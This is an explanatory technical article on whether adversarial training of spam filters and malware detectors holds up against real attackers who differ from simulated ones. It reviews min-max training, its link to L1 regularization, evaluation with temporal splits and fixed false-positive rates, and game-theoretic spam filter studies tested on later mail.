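# Does adversarial training help when the real attacker differs from the simulated one?

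## What adversarial training is and how its transfer is tested

Adversarial training, or hardening, means training a classifier on inputs that an attack has altered, so that it learns to label them correctly. The classifier may be a spam filter, a malware detector, an image recogniser or a program that screens requests to a language model. Its builders expect some people to alter inputs on purpose to get a wrong label. For example, a spammer may misspell a word that counts against the message, or a malware author may pad a file with harmless code. Because the builders can't collect future attacks, they write a procedure that generates attacks, called the simulated attacker, and train the classifier on its output.

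Real spammers and malware authors may not attack the way the simulation does. Experiments have to establish whether training against simulated attacks also protects against real ones, and spam filtering was the first field to study this. Interpreting these experiments requires knowing what the training optimises and which of several quite different tests produced a reported accuracy.

### The min-max objective

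Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, changed this in one place. They let an adversary alter each input first, within a fixed set S of allowed changes, and took the average over the worst results:

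$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input written as a list of numbers, y its correct label, δ the change to the input, θ the parameters of the classifier, L the loss and E an average over the data. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to an example can cause with the current parameters. The outer minimum means adjusting the parameters to lower the average of these worst losses. In practice, the training program alternates between the two steps. It attacks a batch of examples, updates the classifier on the attacked versions with their correct labels, and then computes new attacks, because the updated classifier has different weak points.

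The set S is the mathematical part of the threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. For images, S usually allows each pixel to change by at most a small amount ε. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the same objective for malware detectors, where S typically contains only changes that leave the program working. A realizable attack changes the real object and keeps its function. A feature-space attack changes the numbers the classifier takes as input, whether or not any real file or email could produce them.

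Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the input back into S after each one. Searching for the worst change matters, because training on random noise of the same size gives little or no protection. In a control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, an ordinary network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, two networks trained on random noise got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong, and one trained on the attacks got 17.9% wrong.

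If the adversarial loss is close to zero, no change in S can fool the classifier, and Mądry and colleagues present this guarantee as the main attraction of the formula. The guarantee depends on how well the search finds the maximum loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, warns that a failed attack is no evidence of robustness, since a better search might have succeeded. The guarantee also covers only changes in S, and a real attacker is not limited to those.

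### The linear case, and why hardening acts as regularization

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution, which shows what hardening does to the weights. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, the weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and picks the class by the score's sign. If the correct label y is coded as +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right, and a larger margin means the score would have to change more to make the answer wrong.

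Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. The margin becomes y(w·x + b) plus the sum of the terms y·wⱼ·δⱼ, one for each feature j. The attacker can treat the features separately, since the limit on one does not depend on what happens to the others. Each term is smallest when δⱼ has size ε and the sign opposite to y·wⱼ, and its value is then −ε|wⱼ|. Adding up gives

$$\text{worst margin} = y(w\cdot x + b) - \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|)$$

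If a loss never rises as the margin grows, it is largest at the smallest margin, so the loss at the reduced margin can replace the inner maximum. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes this replacement for a general loss and for other ways of measuring the size of a change. For instance, if the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the Euclidean length of w replaces the sum of absolute weights. For logistic regression, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives the resulting loss, without the constant b, as ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)), where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same loss in 2014, but their printed formula gives the penalty the wrong sign for one of the two classes.

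Regularization penalizes large weights during training so that the classifier does not fit chance patterns in its training sample. L1 regularization, called the lasso when used in regression, is a common form that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. The same quantity arises in adversarial training because an attacker can exploit any weight placed on a feature, so training favors a weight only when its benefit outweighs that vulnerability. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) found that the lasso and adversarial training against per-feature changes produce extremely similar solutions as the strength of each varies, with many weights at exactly zero in both.

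A two-point dataset from a proof by Feng and Paudice shows the effect. The points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), belong to the same class, with ε = 1/4 and no constant b. Ordinary training tends towards weights in the proportion 2 to 1. The worst allowed change moves the points to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), and adversarial training tends towards the proportion 1 to 0. The second feature's relative weight tends to zero because the attacker can reduce that feature to zero in the first point. Longer training therefore does not bring the two classifiers' weights into the same proportion. Feng and Paudice prove that the adversarially trained weights converge to a robust direction of this sort for any constant step size, provided a linear boundary still separates the classes after every allowed change.

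The match with L1 regularization is close but inexact. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the penalty is inside the loss, so it shrinks for examples that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty still applies. They add that adversarial training makes underfitting worse. The equivalence is exact for the support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for a wide margin. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that if the attacker has one budget to share among all the training examples, and the data are not perfectly separable, training against the worst case is the same as adding a standard penalty on the weights. Training a regularized support vector machine is therefore already adversarial training against a rather weak attacker. Outside linear models, the penalty takes another form.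 *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result that links adversarial training of a two-class classifier to a penalty on a kind of length of its decision boundary.

A hardened classifier may do better on later data because the simulated attacker resembled the real one, or merely because its weights are smaller. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with a penalty on the weights and no simulated attacks. With about 4% error on ordinary digits, the classifiers got 43% of digits attacked with the fast gradient sign method wrong under an L1 penalty and 64% under a penalty on squared weights. Both error rates are high, but a classifier without protection can get nearly every attacked digit wrong (99% in Goodfellow and colleagues' trial on the same pair of digits). Researchers should therefore tune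 the ordinary classifier's regularization too before they credit the simulated attacker with the difference.

### A spam filter with two features

Suppose a spam filter reads two numbers from each message, such as a measure of sales vocabulary and a measure of suspicious links, and flags the message when w·x exceeds 2. The ordinary filter has weights (3, 1). Its builders simulate an attacker who lowers only feature 1, by at most 1. The derivation above also works with a separate limit for each feature. In this case, the worst attack lowers a spam message's score by exactly |w₁|, so the penalty applies only to the first weight. Suppose hardening shifts the weights to (1, 3).

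| Message | Features | Ordinary filter, w = (3, 1) | Hardened filter, w = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, unmodified | (1, 1) | 4, flagged | 4, flagged |
| Spam, feature 1 lowered by 1 | (0, 1) | 1, missed | 3, flagged |
| Spam, feature 2 lowered by 1 | (1, 0) | 3, flagged | 1, missed |
| Spam, features lowered by 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.2, 0.8) | 1.4, missed | 2.6, flagged |
| Legitimate message | (0, 1) | 1, delivered | 3, blocked |

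Hardening helps when the real attacker changes the same feature as the simulated one, and hurts when the attacker changes the other feature. In a mixed attack, the attacker spreads a total reduction of 1 over the two features, with a share a on feature 1. The ordinary filter then scores 3 − 2a and the hardened filter scores 1 + 2a, so the hardened filter is better whenever a is above one half. The simulation therefore doesn't have to match the real attack exactly, but it does have to target the feature that takes most of the reduction.

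Hardening has moved the filter's weak spot without making the filter harder to fool in general. The absolute weights add up to 4 in both filters, so an attacker who lowers both features equally can get past either filter by lowering each feature by 0.5. Xu and colleagues observe that when disturbances are uneven across features, the protection has to be uneven in the same way. A builder who misjudges which feature will be disturbed more therefore protects the wrong one.

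The legitimate message in the last row of the table has the features (0, 1), and so does the spam after the simulated attack. A filter that reads only these two features can't deliver one and block the other, so it can't make the gain in the second row without the loss in the fifth. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) discusses the extreme case, in which attackers imitate harmless samples so well that the two classes overlap. Retraining on the same features is then useless, and the defender has to find new ones.

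### Four tests that reports often confuse

An accuracy figure for a hardened classifier can come from any of four tests.

The simplest test uses unmodified data from the training period and measures clean accuracy. In the example, the hardened filter does worse on this test because it blocks a legitimate message. Zhao describes a general reason for such losses. Many weakly informative features can together give high accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can cancel their combined signal, so a robust classifier has to do without them. Some training schemes raise clean accuracy instead, including one that normalizes attacked inputs separately from clean ones.

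A test on the training attack applies the procedure that generated the training attacks to new examples. The result is often reported as an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. This test shows whether training worked against that attack. If the attack always finds the worst change in S, and S includes leaving the input unchanged, accuracy on this test cannot exceed accuracy on clean inputs. High accuracy here does not show how well the classifier would do against any other attacker.

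An unseen attack can differ from the training attack in its search procedure or in the set of changes it can make. A stronger search within S tests whether training found sufficiently harmful changes. The training objective does not cover changes outside S, such as lowering feature 2. McFadden and colleagues found that hardened Android malware detectors became less robust as the attacker's tools went beyond the set the defender had trained against. But researchers devised those attacks, usually knowing the same literature as the defenders.

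Transfer can also be tested on later data from real adversaries, where no experimenter chose the changes. Next month's malware, for example, includes old files that still circulate, files that somebody altered to escape detection, and new programs that differ for other reasons. Success against simulated attacks does not automatically carry over to such data. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) hardened detectors of Windows malware. The hardened detectors caught more of the simulated attacks but showed no clear gain on real files from the following period.

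### Two ways of scoring

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a poor measure when most inputs are harmless, because a filter that flags nothing scores well. The F-measure, or F1, leaves out the harmless items that the classifier correctly lets through. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious items that are flagged: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For example, if 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious and a detector catches 80 of them with 20 false alarms, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If harmless apps are then removed at random until malware makes up 90% of the collection, the same detector raises almost no false alarms because so few harmless apps remain, and its F1 rises to about 0.89. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of malicious items in the test.

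Many security papers instead report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The experimenters set the threshold so that the classifier flags, say, one harmless file in a thousand, then measure the share of malicious files it catches. This is especially useful for judging hardening, because a classifier can seem robust just by flagging more of everything. In the spam example, with both thresholds at 2, the hardened filter catches three of the four spam messages in the table and the ordinary filter catches two, but the hardened filter also blocks the legitimate message. If both filters must deliver that message, the order reverses. The hardened filter then needs a threshold of 3 and catches only the unmodified spam, while the ordinary filter can use a threshold of 1 and catches three of the four. This is an extreme case because there is only one legitimate message, and the hardened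 filter would keep its lead if such messages were rarer than the permitted false alarms. Still, it shows that a verdict on hardening can depend heavily on the threshold.

Experimenters have to set the threshold on existing data, so the false-positive rate may change on later data. Bošanský and colleagues checked for this before comparing their detectors. On later files, most rates were slightly above the target and a few differed from it by more. The rates were similar for hardened and ordinarily trained detectors.

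### Testing on later data

Many published tests pool data from all periods and split it at random into training and test sets. In a temporal split, every training item is older than every test item. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin, a linear malware detector that reads features such as an app's permissions and its calls to the operating system, had an F1 of 0.85 under random splits. When it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the four later years, its F1 was 0.47. A neural network with the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Random splits overstate a detector's performance because they usually put at least one member of every malware family into the training data, while in real use new families appear.

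Besides order in time, they set two other conditions. Harmless and malicious test items should come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test should also match its real-world share, which they put at about 10% for Android. Testing with too much malware can hide most of the drop in performance. With the time order intact but 90% malware in both training and test data, Drebin's F1 was 0.80.

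Drift is change over time in the data that a deployed classifier receives. Some of it has nothing to do with attackers. For example, when a new version of an operating system adds functions, harmless and malicious programs alike begin to use them. Adversarial drift, according to Sethi and Kantardzic, differs in that it affects only the malicious class, depends on the classifier in use, and is meant to make that classifier fail. Hardening targets this kind of drift, so it can help on later data only to the extent that evasion drives the change. The two kinds are hard to separate in practice. McFadden and colleagues use "temporal drift" to cover changes in the features, in the share of malware, and in how features relate to the correct label. They note that malware authors keep changing their programs both to improve them and to avoid detection, so drift is at least partly entangled with evasion.

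Archived mail is also a limited test because spammers adapt to the filter that is deployed. Spammers who face the filter with weights (3, 1) have reason to lower feature 1, so the hardened filter will look good on mail collected in those years. Once the hardened filter is deployed, the easiest way past it is to change feature 2, and the archive cannot show that response because spammers had never faced the hardened filter. A temporal split on archived data is still the best test that most researchers can run.

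A hardened classifier should be compared with an ordinary one that is regularly retrained, since companies that run such systems retrain them. Degrading more slowly than a classifier that is never updated isn't enough to show that hardening is worthwhile. Bošanský and colleagues show how much retraining matters, using ordinary detectors on files from the antivirus company Avast. On test weeks in October 2019, detectors trained on files from July and early August caught between 60% and 75% of the malware, while those trained on files from September caught over 95%. Their baseline is therefore an ordinary classifier retrained on the latest weeks or months, and they test both it and the hardened classifier on the period that immediately follows.

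They add an upper bound to this baseline by training a classifier on data that include part of the test period, which nobody could have in real use. The gap between the retrained classifier and this upper bound estimates how much any forecast of future attacks could improve performance. Where the gap is small, even a perfect simulated attacker would add little.

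## Spam filters trained against a simulated spammer and tested on later mail

### A spammer who existed only in simulation

By 2004 spammers were getting past filters by inserting harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Filter builders countered each trick by hand. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, proposed calculating the spammer's next move and preparing the filter for it. They treated the contest as a game in which each side has costs and moves once.

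Their filter was naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. It gives each word a number, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail, and flags a message if the numbers add up to more than a threshold. The simulated spammer has access to all these numbers. It gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and, in the simplest version of the game, loses 1 unit for each word it adds. It therefore adds the fewest words that bring the total below the threshold, or leaves the message unchanged if that would take more than about 20 words. In a second version the loss depends on the number of letters added, and in a third the spammer may only replace words with synonyms.

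To respond, the filter needs a new estimate of how likely a spammer is to send a given message x′. Dalvi and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the originals that the spammer would turn into x′:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

A(x) is the message the spammer sends in place of x. The filter can now classify a message that scores just below the spam threshold as spam, because the spammer may turn several different spam messages into that same message.

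The test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the unmodified spam messages. After the simulated spammer added words, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the filter prepared for that spammer missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer used synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 and the other filter missed 164.

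This test was easy because it used the training attack, with the simulated spammer doing exactly what the filter's formula assumes, and because the experimenters split the messages into training and test sets without regard to date. The formula could also fail against a real spammer. If a spammer could easily disguise a message that naive Bayes flags, the simulated spammer would never send it undisguised, so the formula assigns the undisguised message zero probability of being spam and the new filter delivers it. The simulated spammer managed to disguise all 387 messages that naive Bayes had caught. Taken literally, the formula would let all 387 through if a real spammer sent them unchanged. The published results do not cover this case, though Dalvi and colleagues noted that the same behavior helps legitimate messages that resemble undisguised spam get delivered.

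The word-adding game never settled, even after many rounds, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail, and the next filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The spammer then drops them, so the following filter treats them as harmless again, and the spammer goes back to using them.

### The filter and the senders as two players

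In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2012), Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer tested adversarial training on mail that real spammers sent later. They model filtering as a game in which two players move without seeing each other's choice. One player chooses the filter's weights w. The other represents all senders, both spammers and legitimate ones, and changes each training message xᵢ into ẋᵢ.

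They built two filters on this plan, Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine. With equal weight on all n messages, the costs in the logistic version are

$$\text{filter:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\, w\cdot \dot x_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_f}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$\text{senders:}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\!\big(1+e^{\,w\cdot \dot x_i}\big) + \frac{\rho_s}{2n}\sum_i \lVert \dot x_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

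The label yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The filter minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights. The first term the senders minimize rises with the spam score of every message, whatever its label, because no sender wants their mail blocked. Both players therefore benefit when legitimate mail gets a low spam score, whereas under the min-max objective, whatever hurts the filter benefits the adversary.

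The senders' second term is a penalty for changing a message. It grows with the square of the change, so doubling the change quadruples the penalty. The number ρₛ scales the penalty. In part, the penalty reflects the fact that a sales message altered too heavily no longer sells anything.

Setting the derivative of the senders' cost to zero gives their best reply to a filter w:

$$\dot x_i = x_i - \frac{s_i}{\rho_s}\, w, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot \dot x_i}}$$

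The senders move each message in the direction that lowers its score fastest. The factor sᵢ is near 1 for a message with a high spam score and near 0 for one with a low score, so spam moves a lot and legitimate mail hardly moves. On mail from an email provider, Brückner and colleagues calculated that the senders add an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and delete 31.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.0 for each legitimate message. These changes are made to the messages' feature vectors, so nobody has to write an email that matches them.

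A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. The builders train the filter by finding this pair and keeping w. If there are several equilibria, the filter may play its part in one while the senders play theirs in another, and the outcome can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium. Kanzow had found an error in the proof of an earlier version, and the corrected condition for the logistic filter with equal weights is simple:

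$$\rho_f\,\rho_s \ge 1$$

Roughly, if changes by the two sides, taken together, are penalized heavily enough, their reactions to each other stay moderate and settle on a single solution. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Runs from random starting points still agreed when the product was down to a quarter, and some failed to converge or reached different solutions only when the violation was larger. The guarantee also requires a minimum of ordinary regularization. For example, with the ρₛ of 8 that the experimenters chose for the logistic filter, ρ_f has to be at least 1/8.

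### Four collections of dated mail

Brückner and colleagues used four collections of email in order of date.

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An email provider's mail | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The experimenters' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007, a public test collection | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

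*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), a companion paper by two of the three experimenters on the same collections, gives the clearest account of the test procedure. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest emails, trained every filter on this sample, and repeated the draw 20 times. They split all the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and calculated each filter's F-measure on each block. This is a proper temporal split, and in three of the collections the last block is years newer than the training mail.

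Four collections with 20 blocks each give 80 comparisons between any two filters. A filter won a comparison if its average F-measure over the 20 draws was higher and the difference was significant at the 5% level. The table gives wins and losses from the 2011 preprint. It includes an older hardened filter by Globerson and Roweis, whose simulated spammer deletes up to 25 words from each message in whatever way hurts the filter most.

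| Hardened filter | Against the ordinary support vector machine | Against ordinary logistic regression | Against the word-deletion filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash support vector machine | 65 to 2 | 71 to 2 | 24 to 3 |
| Nash logistic regression | 57 to 8 | 59 to 5 | 22 to 4 |
| Word-deletion filter | 16 to 13 | 22 to 7 | – |

Filters trained on simulated attacks did better on mail that real senders wrote later. The gain was clearest on the provider's mail. On TREC 2007 the filters performed similarly, with a slight advantage for the Nash support vector machine. Brückner and colleagues attribute this to the short period the collection covers, in which old and new mail hardly differ. Their explanation fits the idea that training on simulated attacks helps by preparing the filter for change. But the other three collections can account for at most 60 of the 65 wins, so at least five came from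 TREC 2007, where the mail had changed little.

The counts are weaker evidence than they appear. They omit the size of each gain, and a tiny difference counts as a win if it is consistent. The 80 comparisons are also not independent, because neighboring blocks contain similar mail and every filter for a collection was trained on the same 4,000 emails. It is more accurate to treat them as evidence from four collections of mail, one of which covers a very short period. In the mailing-list collection, the spam and the legitimate mail come from different places, so a filter can score well by recognizing the source.

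### What happens if the senders do as predicted

A separate experiment in the preprint used only mail from the training period, either unchanged or altered as the equilibrium prescribes. The simulated senders' changes were calculated from their own sample. These are the average F-measures for logistic regression.

| Collection | Unchanged mail: ordinary | Unchanged mail: Nash | Altered mail: ordinary | Altered mail: Nash |
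|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, hardening reduced performance by 0.033 when the senders left their mail unchanged and improved it by 0.013 when they played the equilibrium. If mail alternated between these two conditions, the Nash filter would have the better average only if the senders played the equilibrium more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists the threshold is about 14%, because hardening barely reduced performance on unchanged mail there. The Nash support vector machine showed a smaller drop on unchanged mail, 0.016 on the provider's collection.

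Together with the dated test, the provider's figures are good evidence that the mail changed in a way that suited the Nash filter, which was clearly worse on unchanged mail from its own period but better on later mail. The figures don't show whether spammers caused the change by evading filters. Spam may also have changed because spammers had new things to sell, and a filter that relies less on particular words would handle that better too.

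### No retraining, and very little training data

All the filters in the dated test learned from old mail once and then ran for up to seven years without an update. The experimenters say that modeling a filter whose owner keeps adding new mail to the training data requires a repeated version of the game, but they did not test this. Others were already trying to reduce the work of retraining. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a set of classifiers for blog spam that can detect when its performance may be slipping and retrain without anyone labeling new examples. Bošanský and colleagues compared hardened classifiers with retrained ones on Windows malware and found no clear gain.

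Each filter also learned from only 400 messages, although the provider's collection contains 541,713 distinct terms. With so little evidence per word, almost any regularization helps. Brückner and colleagues varied the sample from 50 to 3,200 emails and found that the advantage of the Nash filters shrank as the sample grew. A large provider has far more than 3,200 labeled emails, so the experiment makes hardening look more useful than it would be in practice. The Nash filters also took much longer to train, up to 150 times as long with one of the two algorithms.

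### The price of changing a message

The parameter ρₛ determines how far the simulated senders move, so the simulation is only as realistic as the value chosen for it. If ρₛ is too high, the filter is trained against changes that are too small, and if it is too low, the filter loses accuracy by guarding against changes that nobody makes. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρₛ from recent mail by training on messages from the oldest 2,000 emails with many values of ρₛ and comparing the results on messages from the next 2,000.

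Tuning the simulated spammer's penalty ρₛ on the newer messages didn't work. It hardly affected the F-measure on those messages, which were too similar to the training mail to show how much spammers would eventually change theirs, but it mattered much more on mail from the following years. The experimenters chose the values that generally did best on the newer messages, 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, and used them for all four collections. The filter's own penalty, ρ_f, was easier to estimate.

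The strength of the simulated attacker matters most in the period for which no data exist yet, which is the paper's most awkward result for anyone who wants to use the method. Still, the test on later mail went well with one rough estimate of that strength per filter, so a precise one may not be necessary.

### Regularization and the threshold

Tuning ordinary filters can change these counts almost as much as hardening does. In the preprint, the ordinary support vector machine beat ordinary logistic regression in 40 comparisons and lost 2. In the companion paper, with the same four collections and the same sample size, it won 6 and lost 44. Neither filter was trained against a simulated attacker. The most likely cause is the choice of regularization, since the companion paper describes tuning by cross-validation within the 400 training messages, while the preprint describes using newer messages.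 If tuning can reverse 40 significant wins, a hardened filter's 65 wins don't prove that training against the simulated spammer helped.

The companion paper contains a more specific reason for doubt. One of its simulated senders has a linear cost, and the best reply of that sender is to lower the score of every message, spam or legitimate, by the same amount:

$$w\cdot \dot x_i = w\cdot x_i - \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\rho_s}$$

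Brückner and Scheffer show that a support vector machine trained against this sender is identical to the support vector machine with uneven margins, an existing method that involves no attacker and requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

Part of its effect is to lower the threshold for flagging a message. Suppose that ‖w‖² is 4 and ρₛ is 8. Every score is then 0.5 lower during training than in use, and the filter learns to separate the classes at zero on these lowered scores. In use the 0.5 is not subtracted, so the filter flags any message that would have scored above −0.5 in training. This makes it more likely to flag both spam and legitimate mail. If later spam tends to score lower than old spam, the filter catches more of it, but lowering the threshold of an ordinary filter would also catch more.

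This version of the game beat the ordinary support vector machine 54 to 6 and ordinary logistic regression 48 to 6. Both papers report only the F-measure and never compare the filters at a fixed false-positive rate, so their results don't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of better weights. The training samples were also half spam regardless of the share of spam in later mail, so the ordinary filters may not have had a suitable threshold to begin with. The Nash filters are a less extreme case because their simulated senders move spam much further than legitimate mail, but lowering spam scores during training still pushes the filter in the same direction.

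### Worse and better guesses about the spammer

The Nash filters are based on the assumption that spammers cannot see the filter before they act. Brückner and Scheffer point out that spammers can send test messages to learn what gets through, so a filter builder may be unwise to rely on the Nash equilibrium. Their companion paper therefore uses a Stackelberg game, in which the filter builder moves first and the senders know the filter's weights before they respond.

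The extra knowledge made little difference on real mail. With the same logistic cost for the senders, the Stackelberg filter won 16 comparisons against the Nash filter, lost 14 and tied 50. The senders' goals mattered much more. Brückner and Scheffer also trained a filter against a worst-case sender who tries to maximize the filter's loss, as in the min-max objective. That filter won 9 comparisons and lost 48 against the logistic Stackelberg filter, and won 2 and lost 57 against the Nash filter. It beat ordinary logistic regression 29 to 0.

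The difference in cost functions may explain why the pessimistic simulation did worse. Its worst-case sender increases the loss on all messages, so the simulation includes legitimate senders who rewrite their mail to look like spam. A filter trained on this learns to tolerate spam-like legitimate mail that nobody writes. In the milder games, legitimate senders want their mail delivered and change almost nothing. Perhaps the most useful finding for choosing a simulated attacker is that how much hardening helped depended on what the builders assumed about the senders' aims. All the filters faced the same later mail, and many had been hardened in some way.

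In 2009, Liu and Chawla had proposed a game with the opposite order, in which the spammer moves first and the filter replies. Brückner and Scheffer object that this spammer reveals how future mail will change, which an adversary would hardly do, and so leaves the filter with an ordinary training problem. Chawla defended the general approach in Computerworld Australia's *spam classifier uses game theory predict attacks*. He claimed that a filter built to anticipate spammers had deteriorated much more slowly than a normal one and needed fewer upgrades, but he gave no figures there. According to The Register's *Boffins use HOT maths MODELS to predict spam of the future* (2013), his colleague Wang's research combined the adversarial component with sparse modeling, which keeps only a small number of features. Sparse modeling is a form of regularization, so a slower decline could come from either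 component.

### A filter that hardly declined in four years

The most impressive figures for later spam come from *Predictive defense against evolving adversaries* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2012). Bošanský and colleagues report that, in this study, an ordinary filter's accuracy fell from 97% to 75% over four years, while the accuracy of a filter based on a game model stayed above 95%. In a later overview of their work, *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012) say that their predictive defense needs significantly less retraining than standard ones and also works against completely new attacks. Judging by its size and dates, Colbaugh and Glass's spam collection is probably the mailing-list one that Brückner and colleagues used. If so, the two groups' results are not independent.

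The 20-point gap after four years depends on the ordinary filter never being retrained. If that filter's performance declined steadily, it lost less than half a point a month. With monthly retraining, it might have stayed close to 97%, slightly above the level reported for the game-based filter. The result is therefore a better argument for hardening where fresh labels are expensive or slow to arrive.

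Colbaugh and Glass model how attackers transform existing data rather than simulate whole messages. Their approach relies on attackers changing in a predictable direction. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013) later checked this assumption on real data in a set of slides, *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*. They tracked the five most significant features in each of six dated collections, two each of spam, phishing and malware. In 28 of the 30 cases, the malicious items moved toward the value typical of harmless ones.

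This is the only direct evidence here that real attackers move in the same direction as the simulated ones. It does not show whether the simulated changes are the right size, which Brückner and colleagues could not estimate. Ten of the 30 cases concern spam. Some of the 28 could also have occurred without any evasion. The most significant features are presumably those that separate the two classes best, and if the researchers chose them on early data, some of them stood out partly by chance. Such features tend to look less extreme in later data even if no spammer tries to evade the filter.

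In the same slides, Colbaugh and colleagues propose making the filter unpredictable. The defender randomly divides the features into groups, trains a separate filter on each group and switches between the filters, so that what a spammer learns by probing is soon out of date. They state a theorem that switching uniformly at random is the best policy if the attacker adapts well or if all the filters are equally good, and that it remains nearly optimal when these conditions hold only approximately. This method addresses probing, which the Nash filters leave out, but its drawback is that each filter uses only part of the evidence.

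### Card fraud and newer spam

All of Brückner and Scheffer's experiments use email. They mention card fraud, which looks like a natural second test, only to motivate the game. They describe how fraudsters adjust the amounts they charge per transaction and per day, and the kinds of businesses they charge from, to avoid triggering an alert.

Dated spam has been plentiful since then. For his master's thesis, *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (2018), Bhuthegowda used spam that Bruce Guenter had collected at decoy addresses from 2000 to 2016, the same kind of source as in the mailing-list collection. The legitimate mail came from the Enron collection, so spam and legitimate mail again had different origins. He trained ordinary logistic regression on single years and measured its accuracy on others. He also trained a filter in an adversarial setting, following Dalvi and colleagues,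 and measured its performance at false-positive rates of 3% and 5%, which would have dealt with the threshold problem. But he tested that filter on synthetic data, with a fixed limit on changes per message, rather than on real spam from later years.

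## Windows malware detectors tested on the next week's or month's files

Bošanský and colleagues compared hardened Windows malware detectors with ordinary ones retrained on the same recent files. They did most of the work in 2022, partly to see whether malware detection would show the slow decline that others had reported for hardened spam filters.

The researchers had three reasons to think that future malware might be partly predictable. A malware family (a group of related malicious programs) that is spreading quickly now will probably keep spreading in the next period. Malware authors also copy one another, so a new kind of encryption or a newly exploited vulnerability in one family tends to appear in others. They also lose income when the major antivirus programs detect their files, which gives them a reason to make small, easy changes that break whatever pattern a detector relies on.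 Adversarial training simulates only these evasive changes, so the researchers also tested a generative model that learns from how malware had changed in the past.

### Two collections of dated files

The detectors use 2,381 numbers computed from each file without running it. These numbers describe properties such as how often each byte value occurs in the file, its text strings, its header and the functions it imports.

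EMBER2018, a public collection, holds these numbers for a million Windows programs, each dated to the month. Bošanský and colleagues trained on three months and tested on the next, nine times through the year. Their other collection, from Avast, has 3,679,159 files from July to December 2019, with about 10,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious files for each day. On this collection they trained on four weeks and tested on the following week, which gives about 22 test weeks.

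EMBER2018 is the weaker of the two datasets for studying drift, because a month is a long time in malware detection and the files are unevenly spread over the year. Kan and colleagues also note that EMBER's creators deliberately put more elusive malware into the 2018 edition, so its malware is probably harder to detect than a random sample from that year.

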